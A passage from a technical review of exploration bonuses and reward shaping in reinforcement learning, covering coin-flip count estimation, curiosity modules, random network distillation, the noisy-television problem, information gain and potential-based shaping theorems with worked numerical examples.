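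Lobel and colleagues do without a density model. They object that the original method requires a model that outputs proper probabilities, is learning-positive and updates exactly once per visit, which excludes many powerful networks and standard training methods. Their alternative uses random coin flips. On every visit to a state, the agent draws a random label of +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict the label from the state. Since the labels are random, the best prediction for a state is the average of all the labels it has received. After n visits, the square of that average is 1/n in expectation. After three visits, for example, the average is ±1 with probability 1/4 and ±1/3 with probability 3/4, so the expected square is

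1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3.

The agent flips several coins per visit to make the estimate more reliable. With 20 coins, the estimate of 1/n is typically off by about 30 percent when n is large.

Lobel and colleagues prove that the expected square is correct and that coin flips give the least noisy estimate of any labels with the same mean and variance. They also show that a linear predictor recovers exact counts if every state has its own feature. In simple visual tasks, their network recovered the true counts where earlier methods could not. They report better results than existing methods on most of nine hard exploration tasks. On Montezuma's Revenge it was only competitive with the leading methods, which they say have arguably been overfit to that game.

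These proofs concern the counts, and an accurate count removes only one of the obstacles to a guarantee for the whole agent. The bonus can also persist if the method stores a limited number of labels. If it keeps only the latest million visits, the count of a state that makes up 1 percent of them never exceeds 10,000, so its bonus before weighting never falls below about 0.01, however long training continues.

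In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine the linear theory with coin-flip counts. Their agent is a language model that receives a prompt, writes a response and learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. This is a bandit problem, because a response doesn't affect the next prompt. They assume that the reward is linear in known features and prove that an agent with a confidence bonus has regret of order √T after T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't cover their practical algorithm, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons and replaces the confidence bonus with 1/√(N + λ), where a coin-flip network estimates the count N.

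They also overstate the link between the confidence bonus and counts, which they say are equal if every prompt-response pair has its own feature. Their data are comparisons, and a thousand comparisons between responses A and B don't show how either compares with C. With λ = 1 and Λ summed over those thousand comparisons, the factor √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) for A is still about 0.7, whereas the count formula gives 0.03. The count bonus can therefore be much too small.

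Even where the theorem applies, the "optimal" policy is the one that maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original language model. The penalty keeps its weight throughout training, so an agent with no regret relative to that policy may still earn less than the highest possible reward.

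## Prediction-error bonuses: curiosity and random network distillation

A prediction-error bonus needs only a network that learns to predict something about the agent's observations, not counts or a density model. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber proposed such a bonus in 1991, and its main weakness, which soon emerged, was that some of the error never goes away in a random environment.

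### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Suppose an agent is watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where every leaf will be, so a bonus for errors in predicting the next image could keep it watching the leaves forever. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use this example to motivate the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which predicts a summary of the next image instead:

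1. An encoder turns each screen s into a list of 288 numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive screens, φ(s) and φ(s′), and guesses which action the agent took between them. The encoder learns along with it.
3. A forward model takes φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
4. The bonus is (η/2)‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖², where η sets the scale.

The inverse model is meant to filter out the leaves. The encoder has to represent the walls and floor so that the inverse model can infer which way the agent moved, but it doesn't need to represent the leaves. If the features omit the leaves, the forward model can't make errors about them.

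Pathak and colleagues want the features to cover whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect the agent, but the inverse model only trains the encoder to cover the first. A car driven by someone else can run the agent over, but its movements may give no information about the agent's last action, so the encoder may leave it out.

Pathak et al. (2017) tested the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. When the agent started 270 steps from the goal, it never learned the task without a bonus but always reached the goal with ICM. When it started 350 steps away, the agent with ICM achieved a perfect score in two of only three runs.

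### Random network distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues replaced the forecast with a made-up exercise. A target network with random weights, which never change, turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers. The bonus for reaching s′ is

‖predictor(s′) − target(s′)‖².

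The target network's outputs have no meaning. They serve only as training targets for the predictor, whose error shows how much it has been trained on similar observations. Burda and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits by training a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training images of it increased.

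A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target on every input, which would remove the bonus from places the agent has never visited. Burda and colleagues take the digit experiment as evidence that ordinary training doesn't generalise that far. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists losing the bonus through generalisation as one of two serious drawbacks of RND, along with the target's need for suitable initial weights.

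A bonus that disappears too early can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, then moved it to the third level. It covered an average distance of 319 without further training, but only 98 after more training on curiosity alone. The agent had got stuck at a difficult point, and because everything before that point was familiar, it received almost no bonus and its policy slowly deteriorated.

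Both methods are several years old, and recent papers often use ICM as a baseline. In their 2026 memory experiments, Malegaonkar and colleagues used E3B and NovelD instead. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies RND by sampling the target's outputs from a normal distribution, which allows analysis of how the bonus converges. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold in practice, because a network tends to treat similar states similarly.

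### Four sources of error

Burda and colleagues distinguish four reasons why a predictor can be wrong:

- It has seen too few similar examples.
- The thing it has to predict is random.
- It lacks necessary information, or is too simple to represent the right answer.
- Its training fails to find the best predictor it could represent.

Only the first has to fade with experience. Suppose the room in the exit example has a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random on every step. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. If the agent predicts the average of the n values it has seen so far, its expected squared error is

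0.25 × (1 + 1/n).

The 1/n part comes from too little data and goes to zero, while the rest is irreducible. With a bonus weight of 0.05, the bonus starts at 0.025 and never falls below 0.0125. This floor is above the limit of 0.01 for γ = 0.99, so the agent never leaves. With a weight of 0.03, the bonus falls below 0.01 once the agent has seen four values, and leaving becomes the best policy.

A deterministic screen can have the same effect. If it alternates between 0 and 1 but the predictor doesn't receive the previous value, the best prediction is still 0.5 and the error stays at 0.25.

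RND removes the second and third sources because its target is a fixed function of the observation and the designer can choose a predictor that can represent it. The fourth source remains, so the bonus is not guaranteed to reach zero.

Observations that never repeat can also slow the fading of the bonus, just as the clock in the exit room stops a table of counts from working. Each new image has a definite target output, but the predictor has to generalise to images it hasn't seen. If the target and the predictor were both linear functions of 1,000 pixels, 1,000 random images would almost certainly be enough to learn the target exactly, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

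RND also divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted bonus totals. This rescaling makes it easier to use the same settings in different games, but it can also make the bonus fade more slowly. Suppose the raw bonus falls as 1/√t over t steps and the running estimate gives all past steps equal weight. Between step one million and step one billion, the raw bonus falls to about a thirtieth, but the rescaled bonus falls by less than half. If the estimate covered only recent steps and all prediction errors shrank by the same factor, the rescaled bonus wouldn't fade at all.

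### The noisy television

The usual illustration of irreducible error is a television that shows white noise. An agent that gets a bonus for failing to predict the next image can earn it forever by watching. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that this problem remains even with a perfect model. If the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, its expected value under a perfect model is the entropy of the outcome, so the agent is drawn to the most random transitions.

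ICM can filter out some kinds of noise. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the agent's view with white noise, which the agent couldn't control, the ICM agent still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. But if the agent has a remote control that changes the picture on a TV, the inverse model can use the change to infer that the agent pressed the button. Training then pushes the encoder to represent the picture, and the forward model can't predict the next one.

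The large-scale study tested this in another maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Without a bonus, the agent never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus, it typically learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, both with ICM's features and with those of a fixed random network, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, given enough time.

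The television therefore attracted the agent less strongly than the thought experiment suggests. A bonus from noise can delay learning even when it is too small to change the best policy. The maze experiment doesn't show whether the bonus changed the best policy in the failed runs or only slowed learning.

Stronger evidence comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the noise came from the game's controls instead of a television. The RND paper compared RND with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, keeping the rest of the method the same. The agent with the next-observation bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The experimenters had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action 25 percent of the time, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. The final average score with this bonus was 400, compared with 8,152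 for RND and 2,497 without any bonus. RND avoids this problem because its predictor works on the observation the agent has just received and doesn't have to predict which room comes next.

### Dancing with skulls

Once the RND agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in the game Pitfall!. They suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the predictor's error high.

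If that is right, the error is reducible and the bonus should eventually fade, but slowly, because the agent gets little practice at surviving next to a skull. The agent may also have given up little of the task reward it knew about. When an agent expects no further task reward whatever it does, its estimated action gap is close to zero, so even a tiny bonus is enough to determine its next action. Burda and colleagues observed the habit but didn't measure how much task reward the agent lost because of it.

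The agent was still far from optimal, but partly for a different reason. To finish the first level, it has to save keys for two final doors rather than use them earlier on other doors for an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus gave it too little incentive to do this. One run visited all 24 rooms and finished the level once, with a score of 17,500, but the average score in that experiment was 7,570 after 1.6 billion frames.

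### Separate values for task and bonus

PPO, the learning algorithm in these experiments, estimates future rewards to judge which actions to make more likely. RND uses two value heads for this, V_E to estimate the future task reward and V_I to estimate the future bonus, and judges actions by a weighted sum of the two estimates.

Using separate value heads for the task reward and the bonus doesn't by itself change the objective. If both rewards have the same discount factor and stop at the same time, the value of their sum is the sum of their values. Burda and colleagues expected two heads to work better than one even in this case, but found no benefit. The purpose of the split is to let the designer treat the two rewards differently.

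"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports its best results with a discount factor of 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus. This makes long-term task rewards matter without letting the bonus add up over thousands of steps. But using two discount factors can make the agent keep postponing the task reward. Suppose the bonus in the exit example is 0.005 per step. Compared with leaving now, waiting one more step earns 0.005 and reduces the discounted value of the task reward by only 0.001. Staying forever is worth only 0.5, compared with 1 for leaving now, so the best plan is to wait 178 steps and then leave. After 178 steps the agent faces the same choice, and the best plan is to wait another 178.

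An algorithm that keeps shifting probability towards whichever action currently has the higher value would settle on leaving with a probability of about 0.00125 per step, so the agent would take 800 steps on average to leave. Its discounted task return would be 0.56 instead of 1. With a discount factor of 0.999 for both rewards, it would never leave. The lower discount factor for the bonus therefore reduces the harm, but the resulting policy isn't the best one for any single discounted sum of the two rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the task's discount factor to 0.999 greatly improved scores, but also raising the bonus's discount factor made them worse.

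RND also treats the bonus as non-episodic, so V_I includes bonuses the agent will collect in later games. Burda and colleagues compare the agent to a player who attempts a risky jump into a secret room. If she fails, she has to replay the beginning, but she can still explore in the next game. An agent that counted only bonuses from the current game would be too cautious. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues also argue for this choice on the grounds that a reward that is always positive encourages the agent to stay alive just to collect more of it.

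This can remove the harm in the exit example. Suppose leaving starts a new episode in the same room, with the bonus as high as before. The agent then collects the same bonus whether it stays or leaves, so leaving at once is best however large the bonus is. If the agent loses one step's bonus by leaving, the harm is small. With a bonus of 0.05 and both discount factors at 0.99, an agent that learns as described above would leave with probability 0.19 per step and earn a task return of 0.96. With an episodic bonus of that size, it would never leave. The protection is weaker if the source of noise is deep inside the game, because an agent that ends the episode has to travel back to it.

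The task return has to stay episodic. Otherwise, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this indefinitely. In the experiments that combined the task reward with the bonus, agents found more rooms when the bonus was non-episodic than when it was episodic, but their average scores were similar.

### How bonuses changed behaviour in simple mazes

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, studied how bonuses change agents' behavior. They trained agents on five small grid maps, with ten runs for each combination of map and method, and compared PPO without an added bonus to PPO with a count bonus, an entropy bonus or ICM. They also tested a correction intended to keep the optimal policy unchanged. Agents earned more task reward the faster they reached the goal.

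The effects varied by map. On a small map with a locked door, two of the ten runs without a bonus never learned the task, while agents with a count bonus or ICM learned it reliably. On a map with two doors that the agent had to open in the right order, two runs without a bonus also failed, and all runs with a count bonus or ICM succeeded. The entropy bonus led to a poor policy on that map. On a map of four connected rooms, the agent earned less on average with each of the three bonuses than without one. On a larger version of the locked-door map, the agent succeeded only with the count bonus, and only in four of the ten runs.

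To measure changes in behaviour, the researchers compared how much time agents trained with and without an added bonus spent on each tile. Their score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. For ICM it ranged from 0.27 on an empty map to 0.77 on the map with two doors. A high score doesn't mean that the bonus did harm, because the policies trained without one were often not optimal either, and on some maps the agents with a bonus took more efficient routes. Two runs without a bonus would also differ from each other, but the results don't include a score for that difference.

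Training was also fairly short. The paper gives its length as 20.48 million frames in one place and 10 million in another, but its discussion gives about 2 million, which matches 1,000 rounds of 128 steps in 16 parallel environments. On three of the maps, the count bonus had a weight of 1 and equaled 1/√n for a state seen n times, so it stayed above 0.01 until n reached 10,000. In 2 million frames, an agent can see at most about 200 states that often. The agents' final policies therefore still reflected substantial bonuses, and the experiment can't show where they would have converged. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues expect that, given enough time, a diminishing bonus such as the count bonus would lead to the same result as training without one.

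### Rewarding only what the agent can still learn

Rewarding improvement in prediction, rather than prediction error, is one way to avoid the noisy-television problem. An agent watching white noise doesn't get better at predicting it, so it receives no bonus. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* describes this as the first proposed solution to the problem. Pathak and colleagues and the RND paper both describe it as too computationally demanding to use at scale.

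Information gain is the Bayesian version of the idea. Instead of a single model, the agent has beliefs about many possible models. Caron and colleagues write the expected information gain from an action as

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

The first term is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which model was right. If the agent knows a coin is fair, every model predicts heads with probability 0.5. Both terms are 0.69, so the expected gain is zero. If the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the total uncertainty is again 0.69, but each model predicts one outcome with probability 1, so the second term is zero. The expected gain is then 0.69, and a single toss shows which model is right. A bonus for surprise would be the same for the first toss of either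 coin.

Caron and colleagues prove that this bonus fades if the agent's beliefs converge to the truth, its initial beliefs do not rule out the truth, and the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise that is equally strong everywhere. These assumptions exclude the third and fourth sources of error.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guaranteed rate can be very slow. After n observations, it is

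n^(−1/(2 + d/α)),

where d is the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and α measures how smooth the unknown function is. One of their test tasks has a walking robot with 27 state features and 8 motor controls, so d = 35. With α = 2, it takes about 740,000 times as much data to halve this rate. The actual bonus may fade faster, since the rate is for data that the agent doesn't choose actively.

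Exact beliefs are impractical for large networks, so the experiments mostly use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task, and measure how much their predictions disagree. Disagreement is only a substitute for information gain. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction, the bonus is zero even though the agent has more to learn. The bonus also never fades if the networks continue to disagree however long they are trained. For example, two networks that predict heads for a fair coin with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 produce a bonus of 0.02 per toss. With a weight of 1, that is twice the bonus needed to keep the agent in the exit example from leaving.

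Caron and colleagues tested the ensemble's information-gain bonus on Mountain Car with added noise. In one version the noise was equal everywhere, and in another it was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. The information-gain bonus approached zero in both, while prediction error and the entropy of the predictions levelled off at higher values. The result with uneven noise goes beyond what the proof covers.

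An agent then planned with its learned model. With the information-gain bonus, it solved the task within 1,000 steps in 17 of 20 runs with even noise and 18 of 20 with uneven noise. With entropy as the bonus, it succeeded in 10 and 8 runs, respectively. But the information-gain bonus was not enough by itself to make learning fast, because with even noise, an ordinary PPO agent that received it without planning never solved the task within 1,000 steps.

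### When maximising the bonus is poor exploration

Viteri and colleagues ask whether a policy that maximises a bonus gathers the most useful information. Their example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns its display off. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but its display keeps responding to button presses with digits in random colours. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode and knows exactly how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

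Inspecting is clearly more informative than playing, since an agent that inspects can simulate the display itself. An agent that plays can never work out the missing answer, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent.

Yet with a bonus for surprise, the best policy is to play, whatever the discount factor. The first observation has an expected surprise of 2 bits in either mode. After that, the display's random colour adds 1 bit each time it lights up, and a display that is off adds nothing. The agent's predictions are as good as they can be, so this surprise comes entirely from the second source of error. Viteri and colleagues prove a similar result for a count bonus when the agent maximises its total over any fixed number of steps that is at least 64. The result also holds for empowerment, a bonus for having more influence over future observations.

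These proofs don't cover RND. The machine produces only four different observations, so an RND predictor should soon learn the target's output for all of them. The bonus would then vanish in both modes, giving the agent no reason to prefer the display, but also no reason to inspect the machine.

Rewards for changes in belief can fail too, because they may favour learning less in several stages over learning everything at once. Viteri and colleagues find that information gain does work as intended if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. The undiscounted total of information gained is then always higher for a policy that explores strictly better.

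## Potential-based shaping: an added reward that provably cancels

Instead of rewarding novelty, a designer who knows roughly where the goal lies can reward the agent for getting closer to it. This is called reward shaping, and early attempts at it failed much like the bonus that keeps an agent in the exit room. These failures led to a theorem about which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged, however large they are.

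### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent earned extra reward whenever it rode towards the goal and lost nothing when it rode away, so it kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

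Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with a row of four positions and a goal beyond the last one. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step forward, a step forward and a step back give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can always do better by making one more round trip before it finishes. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip gives −2, the same as it did before the designer added anything.

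### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

By the theorem, r + F then has the same optimal policies as r. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9.

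To prove it, add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so after N steps only −Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N) is left. The last term goes to zero as N grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, so the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

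It follows that every policy's action values change by the same amount in a given state:

Q with shaping (s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The ranking of actions and the action gaps stay the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because the identity holds for every policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls 0.1 short of optimal with the added reward also falls 0.1 short without it.

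In the exit example, suppose the room has potential Φ and the potential is 0 once the agent has left. Each step in the room changes the agent's reward by γΦ − Φ, or −(1 − γ)Φ, which with discounting adds up to −Φ if the agent stays forever. Leaving changes the reward by −Φ. Both choices change the return by the same amount, so leaving is still better by exactly 1.

With γ = 0.99 and Φ = −5, the agent receives a bonus of 0.05 for each step it stays. The same bonus earlier kept the agent in the room forever, but it does no harm here because the agent also receives 5 for leaving, as much as it could have collected by staying. Leaving at once is worth 6, compared with 5.99 for waiting one step first.

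Any potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but some help the agent learn much more than others. Klassen points out that learning becomes easy if Φ equals V*. In the earlier example of twenty rooms in a row, with a final reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent would get a total of 0 for every correct button. A wrong button would give it a negative total, from −0.008 in the first room to −0.18 in the last, so it could find the correct button in each room by trying both once. A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate may be good enough.

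Ng and colleagues tested such estimates on a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. The random moves roughly cancel out, so the agent gets about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is −10 at a distance of eight squares. They also tried half that potential.

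### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in at least one environment. Without further assumptions about the environment, such a reward may therefore lead to a suboptimal policy.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose the added reward F depends only on the two states of a move, and the agent can move from any state to any other. Let M(s) be the largest discounted total of F that the agent can collect from s. If it could still collect M(s) whichever move it made first, then M(s) = F(s, s′) + γM(s′) for every move, and F would be potential-based with Φ = −M. So if F isn't potential-based, some move loses an amount Δ of added reward, even if the agent collects as much as possible afterwards. Now suppose the task gives a tiny reward for that move and none for any other. The best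 policy for the task makes the move whenever it can, but if the discounted total of these tiny rewards is less than Δ, the best policy for the sum of the task and added rewards never makes it.

That environment is constructed only to expose the flaw in F, and F may be harmless in other environments. For example, a bonus of 0.05 per step for staying in the exit room, with no bonus for leaving, isn't potential-based. At γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 5, so the bonus changes the optimal policy if the task reward for leaving is 1, but not if it is 10. The novelty bonuses in the symbol-memory task are another example of bonuses that aren't potential-based but provably did no harm.

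*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of one given task. These include more than potential-based shaping, because the optimal actions only have to remain tied for best, while the others can have any lower value. But a designer can't check whether a change qualifies without knowing which actions are optimal. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies without requiring that knowledge.

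### Where the episode ends

The proof needs the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) to vanish, which it may not do if an episode stops after N steps. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two final states. The first gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The starting state's potential is the same for both choices, so the agent only has to compare 1000γ with 100 + 10γ. It wrongly chooses the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

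The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, even if it stops because the agent runs out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but he points out that this doesn't work because it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state uncancelled, and that state also depends on what the agent did.

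In the exit example, a designer could easily make this mistake by giving the outside the same potential as the room, −5. Leaving then yields a return of 1 − 4.95 + 5 = 1.05, while staying forever still yields 5, so the agent stays.

However, the leftover term can help an agent that plans only a few moves ahead. In the earlier corridor, a bonus of 0.05 for every forward move helped an agent that planned two moves ahead but trapped one that planned three. Suppose the bonus is replaced with a potential that is zero at the goal and 0.05 times the number of steps from the start everywhere else. A plan that doesn't reach the goal then ends with a leftover term that is larger the further forward the plan gets, which roughly estimates the rewards beyond the plan. The agent now moves forward and enters the goal however many moves it plans. Grześ discusses a related result for planners that stop early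 with a nonzero potential. That result guarantees an unchanged policy only in the limit of ever longer plans.

Without discounting, nothing shrinks the leftover term. Klassen therefore assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state, where the potential is zero.

### Potentials that change during training

In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out that the γ in the shaping reward must equal the agent's discount factor. Suppose a designer omits γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the exit room has a potential of 5, staying there gives a reward of 0 and leaving gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent never leaves.

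Their main result concerns potentials that change while the agent learns, for example because the designer's program estimates them from the agent's experience. Some researchers had believed that an agent can't converge until its potential does. Devlin and Kudenko prove that the rewards still cancel if the agent uses the potential each state had when it arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in s and s′. The sum is then −Φ(s₀, t₀). To demonstrate this, they ran agents with random potentials that never settled.

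For the added reward to cancel, the agent has to give back exactly the potential it received. Suppose a closet has a potential of 1 when the agent enters, but the visit makes the closet more familiar, which lowers its potential to 0.7. If the agent gives back only 0.7 on leaving, it keeps about 0.3 from the visit. The same mismatch can occur when an agent learns from stored experience (replay), because one stored step may contain the closet's old potential and the next step its new one. Bahrpeyma finds little direct guidance in existing theory on how shaping rewards that change over time interact with replay and neural networks.

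Lidayan and colleagues note that Devlin and Kudenko's proof doesn't cover episodic tasks. According to Grześ, setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode is also sufficient to preserve the optimal policy when potentials change.

The proof also leaves open whether the agent will learn the right ranking of actions, because it only compares their returns from the same moment. A table of Q-values stores one number for each action in a state, while the correct shaped value, Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, t), changes over time. If the agent tends to try one action when the potential is high and another when it is low, the stored values will be wrong by different amounts, which can rank the actions wrongly. Devlin and Kudenko expect any such error in ranking to be temporary under the standard conditions for convergence.

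### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to changing the initial action values in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adjusts a table of action values after every step. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but its initial value for every action in state s is higher than the first agent's by Φ(s). Wiewiora proves that if both have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts.

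In the exit room with γ = 0.99, a potential of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update moves a value a tenth of the way towards its new target. The shaped agent starts with values of 0 and the unshaped agent with values of 5. If both stay once, the shaped agent receives −0.05, and its value for staying falls from 0 to −0.005. The unshaped agent receives no reward and its target is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so its value for staying falls from 5 to 4.995. If both then leave, their values for leaving fall by 0.4, to −0.4 and 4.6. The shaped agent's values are always exactly 5 lower than the unshaped agent's.

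The difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect an agent that chooses by comparing action values. This includes agents that use ε-greedy exploration or most other common rules. The two agents therefore behave identically throughout training.

Q-learning converges to Q* from any starting values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate appropriately. Since shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting values, the shaped agent converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions. Wiewiora's result extends the guarantee from which policies are optimal to how the agent behaves in the long run, at least when Q-values are stored in a table. The potential can affect only how the agent learns before it converges, and which policy it settles on if several are equally good.

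A bad potential can make learning very slow. In the example above, an agent that always takes the action with the higher value spends about 1,600 steps in the room before its value for staying falls from 5 to 1. With starting values of zero, it would leave consistently after its first exit. Wiewiora warns more about values that start too low, which can make the time an agent needs to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With sufficiently high values in a deterministic environment, that time grows only polynomially. Grześ reports a similar condition for R-MAX, which keeps its optimism under shaping if Φ(s) is at least V*(s) in every state.

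The equivalence fails if the potential changes during training, because starting values can't reflect later changes. Devlin and Kudenko see this as an advantage for designers who want to keep influencing how the agent explores.

When several agents learn together, potential-based shaping can permanently affect which policies they learn. It preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. But Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping can lead the group to a different equilibrium by changing how the agents explore, and that equilibrium may be better or worse.

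### Why a novelty bonus doesn't cancel

A count bonus adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts nothing when it leaves. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two new rooms until it has entered each a hundred times. If the bonus is 1/√n for the nth entry to a room and there is no discounting, the bonuses total about 37. A potential-based reward would total zero over the same moves if the agent finished where it began.

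Wiewiora describes this as a guarantee that no cycle of states yields a net benefit. With discounting and negative potentials, however, a cycle can have a positive total shaping reward, as in the exit room with Φ = −5. The agent still has no reason to keep cycling, because it would collect the same total by leaving.

A novelty bonus also depends on the training history, since the hundredth visit to a room brings a smaller bonus than the first. No fixed potential can reproduce this. Devlin and Kudenko's result allows the potential to change over time, so a designer could set Φ(s, t) equal to the count bonus and subtract it when the agent leaves. Several methods convert existing bonuses into this cancelling form. But a converted bonus can encourage exploration only until the agent's value estimates account for the later subtraction, because the agent then has no additional reason to visit a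 new room.

Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, applied the distinction between these two kinds of bonus to the brain. The activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys largely matches the prediction error r(t) + v(t + 1) − v(t), where v is the predicted future reward. But the neurons also respond to novel stimuli that predict no reward, sometimes with a short burst of activity followed by a dip below the normal level. Kakade and Dayan suggest that the neurons carry information about bonuses on top of rewards, including exploration bonuses, which add to the reward, and shaping bonuses, which add to the value. Their earlier paper *Dopamine Bonuses* calls the shaping bonuses "non-distorting". A shaping bonus should produce a burst followed by a dip, since a potential that rises when a stimulus appears has to fall again later. The pattern alone isn't conclusive, because familiar, unrewarded stimuli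 can produce similar responses, which Kakade and Dayan attribute to brief uncertainty about whether the stimulus is a rewarded one.

### Potentials for what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues define potentials on the agent's knowledge as well as its location, because an agent that leaves a closet still knows what is inside. They model learning as a Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), in which the agent begins with a prior probability for each environment it might be in. A state of the BAMDP combines the agent's physical state with its history h, which contains every state, action and reward so far. A policy that chooses an action for every possible history is a complete learning algorithm. The Bayes-optimal algorithm earns the highest expected return while learning, averaged over the prior.

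They divide the value of such a state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth if the agent had learned nothing. The value of information is the additional value from the agent's history. Searching an empty part of a maze has a positive value of information because it leaves less to search, while watching a noisy television has none.

The shaping reward now uses a potential φ over histories:

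F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

Over the agent's lifetime, these rewards add up to −φ(h₀), where h₀ is the history before the agent has learned anything. Lidayan and colleagues prove that an added reward preserves Bayes-optimal learning in every BAMDP if and only if it has this form.

Like the Bayesian policy that Kolter and Ng approximate, a Bayes-optimal algorithm may stop exploring before it finds the best policy for the task. Suppose an agent knows that one lever pays 1 per pull. Another lever has a 5 percent chance of always paying 1.5 and otherwise never pays. At γ = 0.9, pulling the known lever forever is worth 10. Trying the other lever once and then using the better one is worth

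0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.3.

The Bayes-optimal algorithm therefore never tries the second lever, and in 5 percent of cases it loses 0.5 per pull forever. At γ = 0.99, trying the lever is worth 101.55 and never trying it is worth 100, so the algorithm tries it. BAMDP shaping preserves both decisions, including the decision not to try the lever, which can leave the agent with a suboptimal policy.

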